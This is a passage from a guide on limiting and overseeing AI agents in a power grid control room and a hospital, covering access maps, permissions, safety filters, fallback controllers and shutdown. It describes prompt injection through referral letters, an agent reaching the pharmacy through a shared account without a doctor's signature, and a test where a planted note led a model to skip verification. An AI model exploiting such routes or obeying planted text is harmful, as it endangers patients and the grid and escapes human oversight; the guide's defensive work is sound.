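The strength of this objection depends on how much time the work allows. Chowdhury and colleagues timed GPT-5.4 as it chose where to connect small generators to a local network. Although this is planning work rather than an emergency, it shows how long an agent can take to search for a good solution. The table compares GPT-5.4 with a simple rule that ranked locations by their position and the demand they served. Every method except the one without a solver could use power-flow software to check up to ten options.

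| Method | Found the best solution | Average shortfall from the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without a solver | 20% | 9.4% | 147 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 seconds |
| Simple rule with a solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.024 seconds |

With five rounds, GPT-5.4 clearly beat the simple rule, which also made larger mistakes. But it took more than seven minutes, which is too long for a dispatcher who has to act within two. With one round, it was faster but found the best solution less often than the rule did. Agents can answer simpler questions sooner. The agents that Tripathi and colleagues tested took 17 to 27 seconds on average, though that is still far too slow for fault protection.

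Sepsis allows more time. The second version of Epic's model typically flagged patients more than an hour before doctors' first relevant orders. If Case B's agent could achieve a similar lead, a few minutes for its analysis and a few more for a doctor's check would use little of that time. There is a good case for letting the agent flag patients, even though the work is urgent and the data are sensitive. But having time for a doctor's check weakens the case for letting the agent act alone.

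Deciding what to do is harder when nobody is free to check the agent's work. Suppose one doctor covers several wards at night, and a draft order waits two hours for a signature. An agent that acted alone would avoid the delay, but a fabricated allergy record or a hidden instruction could then lead directly to a patient getting the wrong drug.

The hospital can decide separately for each action whether the agent needs approval. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and by how easily staff could reverse them. The agent might call a nurse to the bedside or request a blood test without waiting for approval, while a doctor would still have to sign for the antibiotic. An unnecessary blood test does little harm to one patient, but the hospital would have to limit requests so that a faulty agent couldn't overwhelm the laboratory.

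The same approach leads to a more cautious conclusion in Case A. An unsafe shift in generation could start a cascading failure before anyone reversed it, and conventional software can produce a first answer much faster. The company has good reason to keep the assistant at the "recommend" level and to use it only when dispatchers have time to check its advice. This is consistent with CISA's December 2025 guidance against letting language models make safety decisions.

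An operator that wants to go beyond the agencies' advice should do so only for specific actions. For each one, it should record why waiting would do more harm than acting, what evidence it has about fabrication, prompt injection and unrequested actions, and how staff would reverse a mistake in time.

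## How can an operator limit what the system can reach?

An agent with no route to the pharmacy system can't place an order there, whether because of a fabricated blood result, an unrequested step or a prompt injection. Limits on reach don't depend on the AI behaving well, so they protect against failures that no test revealed. But they work only if they close every route, and a more capable model may find one that the operator overlooked, so the operator has to map everything the AI can reach before limiting it.

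### Mapping every route

The operator first lists every account the AI can use, every tool it can call, every data feed it receives and every network connection open to it. The operator then draws these as a directed graph, in which each point is a system and an arrow from one system to another means the first can read or change something in the second. The assessor follows every arrow from the AI, then every arrow from the systems those reach, and continues until no new systems appear.

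Each arrow needs a label, "read" or "change". In Case B, the agent can read the patient record, and the record can send orders to the pharmacy, but reading doesn't let the agent send an order. The agent can affect a distant system only through an unbroken chain of "change" arrows.

Suppose the hospital believes its agent can only read records and draft orders. The agent needs laboratory results quickly, so the IT department has given it a service account (a login for programs) on the hospital's integration software. Several programs share this account, including one that passes signed orders to the pharmacy.

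| Arrow | From | To | What the permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Patient record | Read, through the agent's own account |
| 2 | Agent | List of draft orders | Change, through the agent's own account |
| 3 | List of draft orders | Pharmacy system | Change, but only after a doctor signs |
| 4 | Agent | Integration software | Read and change, through the shared service account |
| 5 | Integration software | Pharmacy system | Change, through the same shared account |
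| 6 | Pharmacy system | Dispensing cabinet | Change, after a pharmacist's check |

The agent has two routes to the dispensing cabinet. The hospital intended it to use the route along arrows 2, 3 and 6, which requires a doctor's signature, but it can also use the route along arrows 4, 5 and 6 without one. A pharmacist would still check an order that arrived by the second route, but would probably assume that a doctor had signed it.

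The best single change is to arrow 4, where the hospital moves the agent from the shared account to a new one that can only receive laboratory results. The agent keeps its data and the other programs keep working. The hospital also has to change the shared account's password, in case the agent has stored it. Then it should redraw the map and have testers try to place an order in an isolated copy of the network. The other options are worse. Taking away the agent's permission to draft orders (arrow 2) would close only the intended route, and removing arrow 5 would close the dangerous route but also stop signed orders from reaching the pharmacy.

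The invented account is plausible. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a standard for connecting software to health records, notes that integration software commonly provides access to broad sets of data. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term "confused deputy" for a trusted agent that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into acting for them. Here, someone who writes a malicious referral letter could use the agent's access to the pharmacy without having any of their own.

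A map that relies on official documents will miss credentials that staff have left within the agent's reach. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 access keys in a start-up file, including keys to a code repository and an AI provider. The company's security agent, which looked for such problems, could log in to all nine machines. An attacker who took over the security agent would have had access to every agent, so monitoring tools belong on the map too.

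### Keeping the AI outside the control network

The strongest limit is not to connect the system. In Case A, a dispatcher could type the line flows into a separate computer and read the assistant's advice from its screen, though this is slow and risks typing errors. Some systems can work from summaries instead of direct access. *FMRP-LEAN* (2026) describes a laboratory system that gives its AI component only aggregate figures, never individual patients' records. Aggregate figures may be enough to study a laboratory's workload, but the agent in Case B could not use them to find a patient with sepsis.

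The next strongest limit is a one-way transfer, in which the control network sends data out and accepts nothing back. A data diode enforces this physically, for instance with a fibre-optic link that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A firewall can do something similar by letting only the control network open connections, but replies still travel back over those connections, and a mistake in the settings could let in more.

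CISA and its partner agencies encourage operators to push data out of the control network so that the AI has no persistent access into it. In Case A, for example, a standing connection to the energy management system would give anyone who took over the assistant an open route towards the grid's equipment. With a one-way transfer, an attacker could corrupt the assistant's advice but could not use the assistant to send a command.

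The energy management system could send a snapshot of the grid every minute to a server outside the control network, where the assistant would run its checks on a second copy of the simulation software. Engineers would have to decide in advance what to send, because the assistant couldn't request a missing reading. They would also have to keep the second copy up to date, since a simulation that omits a new power line will give wrong results.

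The data would also be older than the readings on the dispatchers' screens. If a snapshot is up to 60 seconds old and the assistant's analysis takes another 80, its advice could be based on the state of the grid 140 seconds earlier. This delay may be acceptable for an overload that builds up slowly, but not immediately after a line has tripped.

One-way transfer protects the equipment better than it protects the data. CISA warns that attackers could use a central store of operational data to plan a more precise attack, and that network diagrams stay useful to them for a long time. The company in Case A can't avoid this risk entirely, because the simulation needs a model of the network.

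When an AI system has to request data from the control network, the operator can use a buffer zone, a separate network between the office and control networks. The AI sends its request to a broker, a server in the zone that checks the request against fixed rules and fetches the data itself. CISA advises operators to require approval for any new AI connection and to route it through their existing buffer zone or jump host, a secured computer that people must log in to before going further. Using an existing route avoids adding another entry point to monitor.

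A broker adds some delay, and staff have to maintain its rules. It also doesn't work as a barrier if it passes on everything it receives. The gateway in Booz Allen's tests had live connections to 14 control devices, which shows why the assessor has to trace the connections beyond the broker.

### Narrowing the AI's accounts

Inside a network, the operator can restrict what each account may do. Read-only access prevents the AI from sending commands, so a person has to carry out every action. The AI could still leak what it reads, or slow down the system that staff are using by sending too many requests.

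If the AI must make changes, the operator can give it narrow write access, meaning permission for one type of change in one place. The agent in Case B might be allowed to create only draft orders, and only for patients on adult wards. Each new function needs a new permission, which makes the system slower to extend. A permitted draft can still be unsafe, so the hospital needs separate limits on its content, such as a maximum dose.

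Time-limited credentials are the weakest of these limits because the agent can use its full permissions until the credentials expire. Suppose the agent drafts orders for 12 patients a day, and each draft requires a credential that lasts five minutes. The credentials are valid for a total of one hour a day instead of 24, so a thief has much less time to use a stolen one. Short expiry times help much less against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction takes effect while the agent is working and has a valid credential.

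They also create a new way for the agent to fail. If the server that issues credentials stops working, the agent can't draft orders, and doctors need to know that they must write their own.

### Separate identities, permitted tools and outgoing connections

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent not on the register. In Case B, this rule would have kept the agent off the shared account, and staff could have seen from the logs which program sent each message. However, staff have to create, renew and delete more accounts. If they forget to delete one, a retired agent may still have access.

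The agencies also recommend a list of permitted tools and versions. An agent with a tool for fetching one patient's blood results can do much less than an agent with a command line, which can run almost any program on the computer. But a tool's name can be misleading. A tool named "get blood results" gives the agent the whole database if it accepts any database query. Assessors should therefore check what each tool accepts, and check again when the vendor updates it.

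An operator can also list the outside addresses an agent may contact and block the rest. If the agent then follows a hidden instruction to send patient data to an attacker's website, the connection fails. Maiti's design allows research agents to reach only an AI provider, a code repository and a project-management service. Such lists need regular maintenance because cloud services change their network addresses, and staff will ask for exceptions. Even with a list, an agent could still copy private data into a permitted code repository.

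The same design keeps access keys away from the agents. A separate program holds the keys and adds the right one to each permitted request. An attacker who controls an agent can't steal the keys, but can still make requests through the program.

Isolating each agent from the rest of its machine seems to add little delay in this kind of system. Maiti estimates that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when the agent opens a connection, while the language model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. The evidence that the whole design works is weaker. The paper's abstract describes the design as already deployed, but a later section describes it as the target of a migration. Maiti is also an executive with an interest in the design's success.

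### Permissions in a health record

Hospitals can set many of these limits through SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health data, and SMART adds a way to specify what each program may do with it. Each permission, or scope, defines whose data it covers, the type of data, and the actions allowed: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) or search (s). The table applies four scopes to Case B. "Observation" includes vital signs and laboratory results.

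| Scope | What it allows | Use in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's observations | Suits an agent that a doctor opens inside a patient's record |
| `user/Observation.rs` | Read and search the observations of every patient the user can access | Broader than a doctor needs to ask about one patient |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Read and search observations with no user involved | Suits continuous monitoring, if the hospital separately restricts it to adult wards |
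| `system/*.cruds` | Read and change every type of data, including types the hospital adds later | Far too broad |

A scope can still allow more than the task requires. HL7 gives the example of an app that needs to add blood pressure readings but receives permission to add any observation. Permission to create medication orders might also cover final orders, not just drafts, so the hospital has to test what the scope allows before relying on it. Newer versions of the standard allow filters, such as one for laboratory results only. But HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* warns that a filter lets through every entry that matches it, even if the entry also belongs to other categories.

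Scopes that are too narrow can also be dangerous, though less obviously. The record system may apply its own restrictions, and HL7 notes that the system can report a successful search while leaving out results the program isn't allowed to see. An agent that can't see a patient's penicillin allergy may conclude that the patient has none. The hospital should include such a patient in its tests and check that the agent reports that its information is incomplete.

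Vendors may not offer the scopes a hospital wants. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), connections to health records typically grant broad access even when an agent needs only one part of one patient's history. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* lists the older, coarser permissions and states that its system does not support writing data back. *ClinGuard* (2026) reports that vendors support read access more consistently than permission to place orders. A hospital that can't get the write access it wants might be tempted to send its agent's drafts through the integration software instead, which could recreate the dangerous route in Case B.

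### How two hospitals drew their boundaries

Keio University Hospital in Tokyo kept its agent away from the live record. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, document three boundaries:

1. **A copy of the record.** The hospital copies its health record into a separate database every 24 hours, and the agent's tools read only the copy.
2. **Five fixed tools.** Four tools retrieve particular kinds of data, such as laboratory results, and one calculates kidney function. The retrieval tools fill in prewritten database queries, so the agent can't write its own.
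3. **One route to the model.** A server inside the hospital handles all requests to the language model, GPT-4.1, and an encrypted connection carries them to Microsoft's cloud.

None of the tools can change the record. But the retrieval tools accept a patient number from the agent, so restricting the agent to these tools would not by itself stop it from requesting the wrong patient's data. Another part of the system has to check that the number belongs to the right patient.

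The boundaries had drawbacks. The data could be a day old, which is recent enough for reviewing past infections but too old for detecting sepsis. Access restrictions also kept the tools from retrieving patients' age and sex, so the researchers added these by hand. In one case where antibiotic data were unavailable, the model reported that the patient had received two drugs, which it had taken from an example in its instructions. The study covered only eight past patients and measured how accurately the agent retrieved information, so it doesn't show whether the boundaries would withstand an attack.

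Stanford Health Care also began with a database that it updated overnight, but clinicians needed current information. Its ChatEHR system now reads the record in near real time through FHIR, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). When a doctor opens the chat window, it uses that doctor's permissions and is set to the patient whose record is open. All requests to language models pass through a single gateway, run by Stanford, that checks authorisation and keeps logs.

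ChatEHR works at a much larger scale than Keio's trial. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions in the first three months. But a system can use its user's permissions only when it has a user. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports that 60% of the system's use is outside the chat window, in connections that automate routine tasks. Scheduled tasks, and the agent in Case B when it monitors a ward overnight, have no doctor whose permissions they can use, so the hospital has to define their permissions itself.

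### Routes that are easy to miss

Remote access for vendors can undo the other limits. In Case A, the assistant may have a read-only account, but a vendor's engineer who can log in as an administrator might be able to change that. The vendor's support computer therefore belongs on the map. The company can keep the vendor's access switched off and open it through the jump host for each repair, though repairs will take longer.

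An operator may also connect an AI system without realising it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that vendors are adding features such as models that predict changes in grid frequency. A utility that buys a new controller could therefore get an AI system and a connection out of its control network along with it. CISA advises operators to ask whether the product can work without continuous internet access, and to keep control of when its AI features are on. Even if the vendor has to disclose these features, the utility should run the device in an isolated network, record every connection the device attempts, and block those connections to see what stops working.

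Cloud hosting puts part of the system on computers that the operator can't inspect. It also adds delay and makes the AI dependent on an outside connection. Running the model locally avoids these problems, and some hospitals already do so. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes an assistant that runs entirely within a hospital's own network. The hospital then has to provide the computing power and maintain the model. Local hosting also does little to improve accuracy. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), several local models retrieved patient information accurately without sending it outside, but clinically significant errors remained.

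Finally, people can carry information between systems that no network connects. In Case A, a dispatcher who copies the assistant's recommendation into the energy management system links the two, so the dispatcher belongs on the map too.

Copying patient records into an AI tool can expose private data. Before ChatEHR, Stanford's staff had to paste parts of patients' records by hand into a separate tool inside the organisation's secure cloud. If a hospital offers no approved tool, or one that is too slow, some staff may paste the same text into a public chatbot. Banning this may only make it harder to detect, so a narrow, well-monitored connection can be safer than none.

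## How can an operator limit what the system can do?

An operator can close every unnecessary route, but it has to leave open the ones the AI needs for its work. If the company in Case A ever lets its assistant carry out shifts in generation, the assistant will need a route to the power stations, and it could send wrong commands along that route. The company can check each command with a safety filter, a separate and simpler program that blocks or corrects any command that would breach a fixed limit. The filter checks the command and not the reason for it, so it works the same way whether the cause is a miscalculation or a prompt injection.

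### Choosing the nearest permitted command

The filter uses the latest readings and a model of the grid to calculate what the AI's proposed command would do. If the result is within every limit, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If not, the filter can send the nearest permitted command, or refuse and hand control to the fallback, which is the non-AI automation or manual procedure that takes over from the AI.

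"Nearest" has a precise meaning here. If a is the command the AI proposes and u is the command the filter sends, the filter chooses u to

minimise ‖u − a‖², subject to g(u) ≤ 0.

The expression ‖u − a‖² is the squared distance between the two commands. When a command changes the output of several power stations, this is the sum of the squared differences at each station. The condition g(u) ≤ 0 stands for all the limits, each written so that a positive number means a breach. *CommonPower* (2024), a software framework for controlling smart grids, uses the term "action projection" for this kind of correction.

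The filter's list of rules has to include that generation must match consumption. Suppose the assistant commands station X to produce 100 megawatts less and station Y to produce 100 more, but X can only cut its output by 60. A filter that trimmed each station's command separately would send −60 and +100, leaving the grid with 40 megawatts too much generation. With the balance rule on its list, the filter sends −60 and +60.

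This method only works for commands that specify an amount. A breaker is either open or closed, so the filter can allow or block a switching command but can't replace it with a slightly safer one.

### How much generation may the assistant shift?

Suppose a storm has raised the flow on the overloaded line in Case A, here called Line 1, to 460 megawatts, 60 above its limit. Each megawatt moved from X to Y lowers the flow on Line 1 by 0.6 megawatts, so the assistant proposes moving 100. But 35% of the shift would be added to the flow on Line 2, which carries 380 megawatts and also has a limit of 400. Its flow would rise to 380 + 0.35 × 100 = 415 megawatts.

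The filter looks for the largest shift, s, that keeps Line 2 within its limit:

380 + 0.35s ≤ 400, so s ≤ 20 / 0.35, or about 57 megawatts.

This would be safe only while every other line keeps working. Grid companies also have to survive the loss of any one component, so the filter needs a second limit. Line 3 carries 200 megawatts, and 20% of the shift lands on it. If Line 3 fails, a quarter of its flow moves onto Line 2, which can carry up to 440 megawatts for a short time in an emergency. The second limit is therefore:

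380 + 0.35s + 0.25 × (200 + 0.2s) ≤ 440.

The left side simplifies to 430 + 0.4s, so s can be at most 25 megawatts. The table compares the possible shifts.

| Shift from X to Y | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 2 if Line 3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 MW | 380 MW | 430 MW |
| 25 MW (permitted by both limits) | 445 MW | 389 MW | 440 MW |
| 57 MW (permitted by the first limit only) | 426 MW | 400 MW | 453 MW |
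| 100 MW (proposed) | 400 MW | 415 MW | 470 MW |

The filter protects Line 2, but Line 1 is still 45 megawatts over its limit. A filter can prevent further harm without solving the original problem, so it should show the dispatcher that it has reduced the command. The dispatcher can then try other power stations. The filter should also notify the assistant, which may otherwise report that Line 1 is back to normal.

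### A simple controller that takes over

If the AI keeps proposing unsafe commands or stops responding, correcting individual commands won't be enough, and something else has to run the process. The Simplex architecture is a standard design for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally proposed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

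The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. This makes it much easier to verify. In Case A, it could be a short program that moves generation between fixed pairs of stations in small steps until every line is within its limit, without trying to find the cheapest solution.

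The difficult part is switching to the simple controller in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to watch for the last moment at which the simple controller could still keep the system safe.

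A grid line can also become too overloaded for the simple controller to correct in time. Suppose Line 2 may stay above 400 megawatts for at most 15 minutes, and the controller can lower the line's flow by 2 megawatts a minute. It can remove 30 megawatts in 15 minutes, so it has to take over before the flow exceeds 430. If the monitor waited until the flow reached the emergency limit of 440, the controller would need 20 minutes to bring it back to 400, five more than allowed.

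*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a practical way to decide whether to leave the complex controller in charge. The monitor calculates what would happen if that controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over. If the process would remain safe, the complex controller can continue. This guarantees safety only if the monitor and the simple controller work correctly, so it makes sense to run them on a different computer from the AI.

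The company also has to decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish designs that return control as soon as the process is safe from designs that wait for a specified condition. Waiting seems better for a control room, where a faulty assistant could otherwise regain control every few minutes. The condition could be that a dispatcher has found out what went wrong.

### What aviation requires of the filter

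Engineers call filters and takeover controllers of this kind runtime assurance. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic runtime assurance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have worked in the same way if an AI had been flying.

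Aviation also has a standard for the method, ASTM F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. An earlier edition dealt with unmanned aircraft, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including authors from the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explain the reasons for the revision.

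ASTM specifies that the runtime-assurance components must meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment, which is the most useful requirement for grids and hospitals. The operator may use an AI it can't fully verify, but it must hold the filter to that standard. In the highest consequence tier, the filter needs the most thorough testing of any part of the system.

With this approach, the operator doesn't have to verify the filter again each time the vendor updates the AI. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance doesn't replace confidence in the main controller. An assistant would be safe but useless if the filter constantly rejected its commands.

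### Dose limits and order checks

Hospitals already do something similar with infusion pumps, many of which contain a drug library where the hospital's pharmacists set limits on each drug's dose and infusion rate. If a nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump won't start. Before a drug reaches the ward, software in the health record or the pharmacy can also check the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines.

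In Case B, these checks would also apply to the agent's draft orders if the drafts pass through the software that runs the checks. The hospital should treat every soft limit as a hard one for the agent, because an instruction hidden in a referral letter could otherwise cause the agent to dismiss a warning. A doctor might also not take the warning seriously, but that is a separate problem with human approval.

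Correcting a dose to the nearest permitted value is a bad idea, even though the same method works for megawatts. Suppose the right dose of an antibiotic is 1 gram, the maximum is 2 grams, and the agent misplaces a decimal point and drafts an order for 10 grams. The software would reduce the order to 2 grams, which is twice what the patient needs but looks like an ordinary dose. If the software rejects the order instead, the doctor can see that something has gone wrong.

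### Limiting how much and how often

A rate limit restricts the number or total size of the commands an AI may send in a given time, so that a repeated mistake does less harm before someone notices it. In Case A, the company might let the assistant shift no more than 25 megawatts in any 15 minutes without a dispatcher's permission, even when the line limits would allow more.

The hospital in Case B might let the agent request up to six blood tests an hour without approval. A faulty agent could still request 144 tests in a day, so the hospital also needs a daily limit, perhaps 30. The agent should alert a nurse when it reaches either limit. If it silently stopped requesting tests, staff might assume that the remaining patients were well.

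Operators should not base these limits on ordinary days alone. A flu outbreak could bring 40 patients who need a test, and a storm could require several large shifts within minutes. Operators can replay their busiest past days to see how often the limits would have blocked a legitimate command, then decide who may raise the limits and how quickly.

### Switching the AI off safely

Dispatchers are unlikely to accept a tool they can't override. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control during a malfunction among the conditions for staff to accept a new tool. Operators should be able to shut the AI off without its cooperation, for example by disabling its login on the systems that receive its commands. Telling it to stop isn't enough, because the problem may be that it misread its instructions.

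Stopping the system halfway through an action can cause problems. In Case A, if a dispatcher switches the assistant off after station X has cut its output by 25 megawatts but before station Y has raised its own, the grid is 25 megawatts short. The shut-off procedure therefore has to complete or reverse any unfinished shift. In Case B, the procedure should mark the agent's unsigned drafts so that a doctor doesn't later sign one that the hospital no longer trusts.

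The operator should also decide in advance when to stop using the AI. CISA advises setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. The operator can base one of these thresholds on the filter's log. If the filter has corrected three of the assistant's last ten commands, the company might switch the assistant off even though no unsafe command got through.

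### Practising without the AI

A fallback works only if staff can still carry it out. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to operate equipment manually, and recommends that existing emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a similar problem with rare emergencies in general, where staff may go a whole career without performing a critical task that they must still be able to do.

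Rehearsals can show whether the fallback is fast enough. Suppose Line 2 is allowed to stay overloaded for 15 minutes, and dispatchers need one minute to notice that the assistant has failed. They have 14 minutes left to find and carry out a solution with conventional software. If an experienced day team takes 12 minutes in a drill but a smaller night team takes 16, the fallback is fast enough only during the day. The company could add staff, start the simple controller automatically, or stop using the assistant at night.

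In Case B, the fallback is the nurses' early-warning score. If nurses stop calculating it because the agent seems reliable, the hospital won't have a fallback when the agent fails. The hospital could keep the score in use on every ward, or switch the agent off for one shift a month. The second option takes less of nurses' time, but the hospital should have someone check that no patient with sepsis goes unnoticed during that shift.

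Official guidance on the details may improve. NIST is developing a guide to trustworthy AI in infrastructure. Its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing function gradually instead of suddenly) among the needs the guide will address, but gives no tests for either.

### A filter on a simulated grid

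*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a filter on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The filter could assess three kinds of command: changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line, and cutting off some consumers to save the rest of the grid. For each command, it calculated the resulting power flows, then checked for overloaded lines, cut-off areas, generators outside their limits and excessive cuts to consumers. It blocked any command that failed a check and referred it to a person or a separately certified controller.

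Rafy simulated an attack in 500 trials, using a program set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time. The program produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check stopped none of them, since a dangerous command can be correctly formatted. A filter that searched the AI's input for suspicious wording let 210 through. The safety filter let none through and blocked no safe commands. It typically took less than a thousandth of a second, though a real grid is much larger than the one tested.

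The perfect score mainly shows that the program worked as intended, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the filter. A second experiment introduced differences between the model and the simulated grid. When the real demand at each point differed from the readings by up to 20%, the filter accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When every line's true limit was 20% lower than the recorded one, it accepted 30.1%. Even a 5% error in the line limits let 10.2% through. Recorded limits that are all too high have a larger effect because they make every line look safer than it is, while errors in demand partly cancel out.

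The company in Case A could protect itself with a margin, but if it treated Line 2's limit as 380 megawatts instead of 400, the line would already be full and the filter would permit no shift. It would do better to find out how accurate its line limits are, particularly in hot weather, when lines can safely carry less.

A filter may also keep a grid running without keeping it within its limits. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested an AI controller on a simulated grid after a line had failed. Out of a possible 200 steps, the grid survived an average of 50 without a filter and 158 with one. But even with the filter, the most heavily loaded line reached an average of 1.14 times its limit. The filter checked only one step ahead and replaced rejected commands with no action, which can't relieve an existing overload.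 The preprint still contains placeholder text where its charts should be, so its figures are weak evidence.

### Should the AI decide when to use the filter?

Some designs give an agent the filter as a tool it can choose to call. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) compared this with a compulsory check. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided whether to let solar installations export more power to a simulated local network. When the check was voluntary, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of unsafe outcomes, nearly all of which came from the filter's own mistakes.

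The company in Case A should still make the check compulsory. Xia also tested a simple program that never used the filter when it was optional. The program caused 72 breaches, all of which were prevented when the check was compulsory. In an earlier experiment without the filter, a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. An operator can't be sure that the next version of its model will be as careful as the present one, and a compulsory check only slightly reduced the useful output of these two models.

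A compulsory filter protects only the route it is on. In Case B, order checks in the health record would not stop an order the agent sent to the pharmacy through the shared account on the integration software. Testers should therefore send unsafe commands along every route on the map. They should also switch the filter off and confirm that no commands get through while it is off.

### Wrong readings and outdated records

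The filter can approve an unsafe action if its data is wrong. Suppose Line 2 carries 395 megawatts, but a faulty sensor reports 380. The filter permits a shift of 25 megawatts as before. If Line 3 then fails, the flow on Line 2 rises to 455 megawatts, 15 above the emergency limit. An attacker who falsifies the readings consistently can mislead both the AI and the filter.

A hospital's dose limit can also fail if it is calculated from wrong data. If a drug's limit is 10 milligrams per kilogram, a patient who weighs 70 kilograms may receive up to 700 milligrams. If someone has entered her weight in pounds, as 154, software that reads this as kilograms will permit 1,540 milligrams.

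Outdated records can be just as harmful. Xia's filter simulated the local network to reject requests that would push the voltage too high. With correct records, it approved 3% of unsafe requests. The table shows the effect of an error Xia introduced into the records, and how much an improved filter helped.

| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary filter | Unsafe requests approved by the improved filter |
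|---|---|---|
| A solar installation listed on the wrong one of the network's three phases | 42% | 12% |
| A line with 60% more impedance (opposition to current) than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| A voltage regulator's setting recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| An installation's automatic voltage control switched off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |

The improved filter read up to four customer meters that were independent of its other data. It then carried out a quarter or half of the requested change and compared the effect with its prediction. This precaution is sensible when a change can safely happen in stages. The company in Case A could move 10 megawatts, check that Line 2 gains about 3.5, and stop if it gains 6.

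The extra checks made the filter more cautious. With correct records, it rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary filter. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so approving unsafe requests and rejecting safe ones would probably both be rarer in everyday use. Some errors in the records also made the ordinary filter too strict. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, it rejected every request, safe or unsafe.

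### Harms that nobody listed

A filter can't prevent a harm that its designers didn't build it to check for. Rafy's filter didn't calculate voltage, for example, so it could approve a command that kept every line within its limit but caused a voltage collapse. In Case B, an antibiotic order can pass every dose and allergy check even though the patient has no infection. The hospital would need a different kind of check to stop the agent from giving antibiotics to hundreds of people who don't need them.

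The operator can use its STPA table of unsafe commands to find missing limits. It can often write limits to block commands given wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. It can't do this for the first row of the table, commands that the AI fails to give, because a filter has nothing to check when the AI overlooks a patient with sepsis. Only an independent search, such as the nurses' early-warning score, can find that patient.

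### Permitted commands that add up to harm

Commands that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Rafy tested only single commands, so that study provides no evidence about sequences. In Case A, the danger could come from a delay in the readings. Suppose the filter receives a new snapshot of the grid every minute, and the assistant sends two shifts of 25 megawatts within the same minute. The filter checks each shift against the same reading of 380 megawatts on Line 2 and permits both. Together they move 50 megawatts, so if Line 3 fails, Line 2 will carry 450. To avoid this, the filter has to add up all the commands that don't yet show in its readings.

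Other sequences cause harm because individually safe actions add up. Station Y might have 100 megawatts of spare capacity that the grid needs in case another power station fails. Four shifts of 25 megawatts over an afternoon could use all of it without overloading any line. In a hospital, a single 1-gram dose of paracetamol is normal for an adult, but six in a day exceed the usual maximum of 4 grams. The operator can set limits on these totals if it has thought of them.

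A grid operator can use a simulator to search for harmful command sequences it hasn't thought of. It could give a test program the same permissions and command filter as the AI system, and have the program try to cause a simulated blackout using only permitted commands. The operator could then add a limit to block each sequence that works. If the program fails after thousands of attempts, harmful sequences are probably hard to find, although a more capable AI might still find one.

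## Can human approval be relied on?

A safety filter can't catch every harmful order, so the hospital in Case B also depends on the doctor who signs each order. Her signature protects the patient only if she has time to judge the draft, information that doesn't come from the agent, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, her signature shows who was responsible for the order but does little to make it safer.

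Even a skilled doctor with plenty of time may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

### How often do experts accept a wrong suggestion?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

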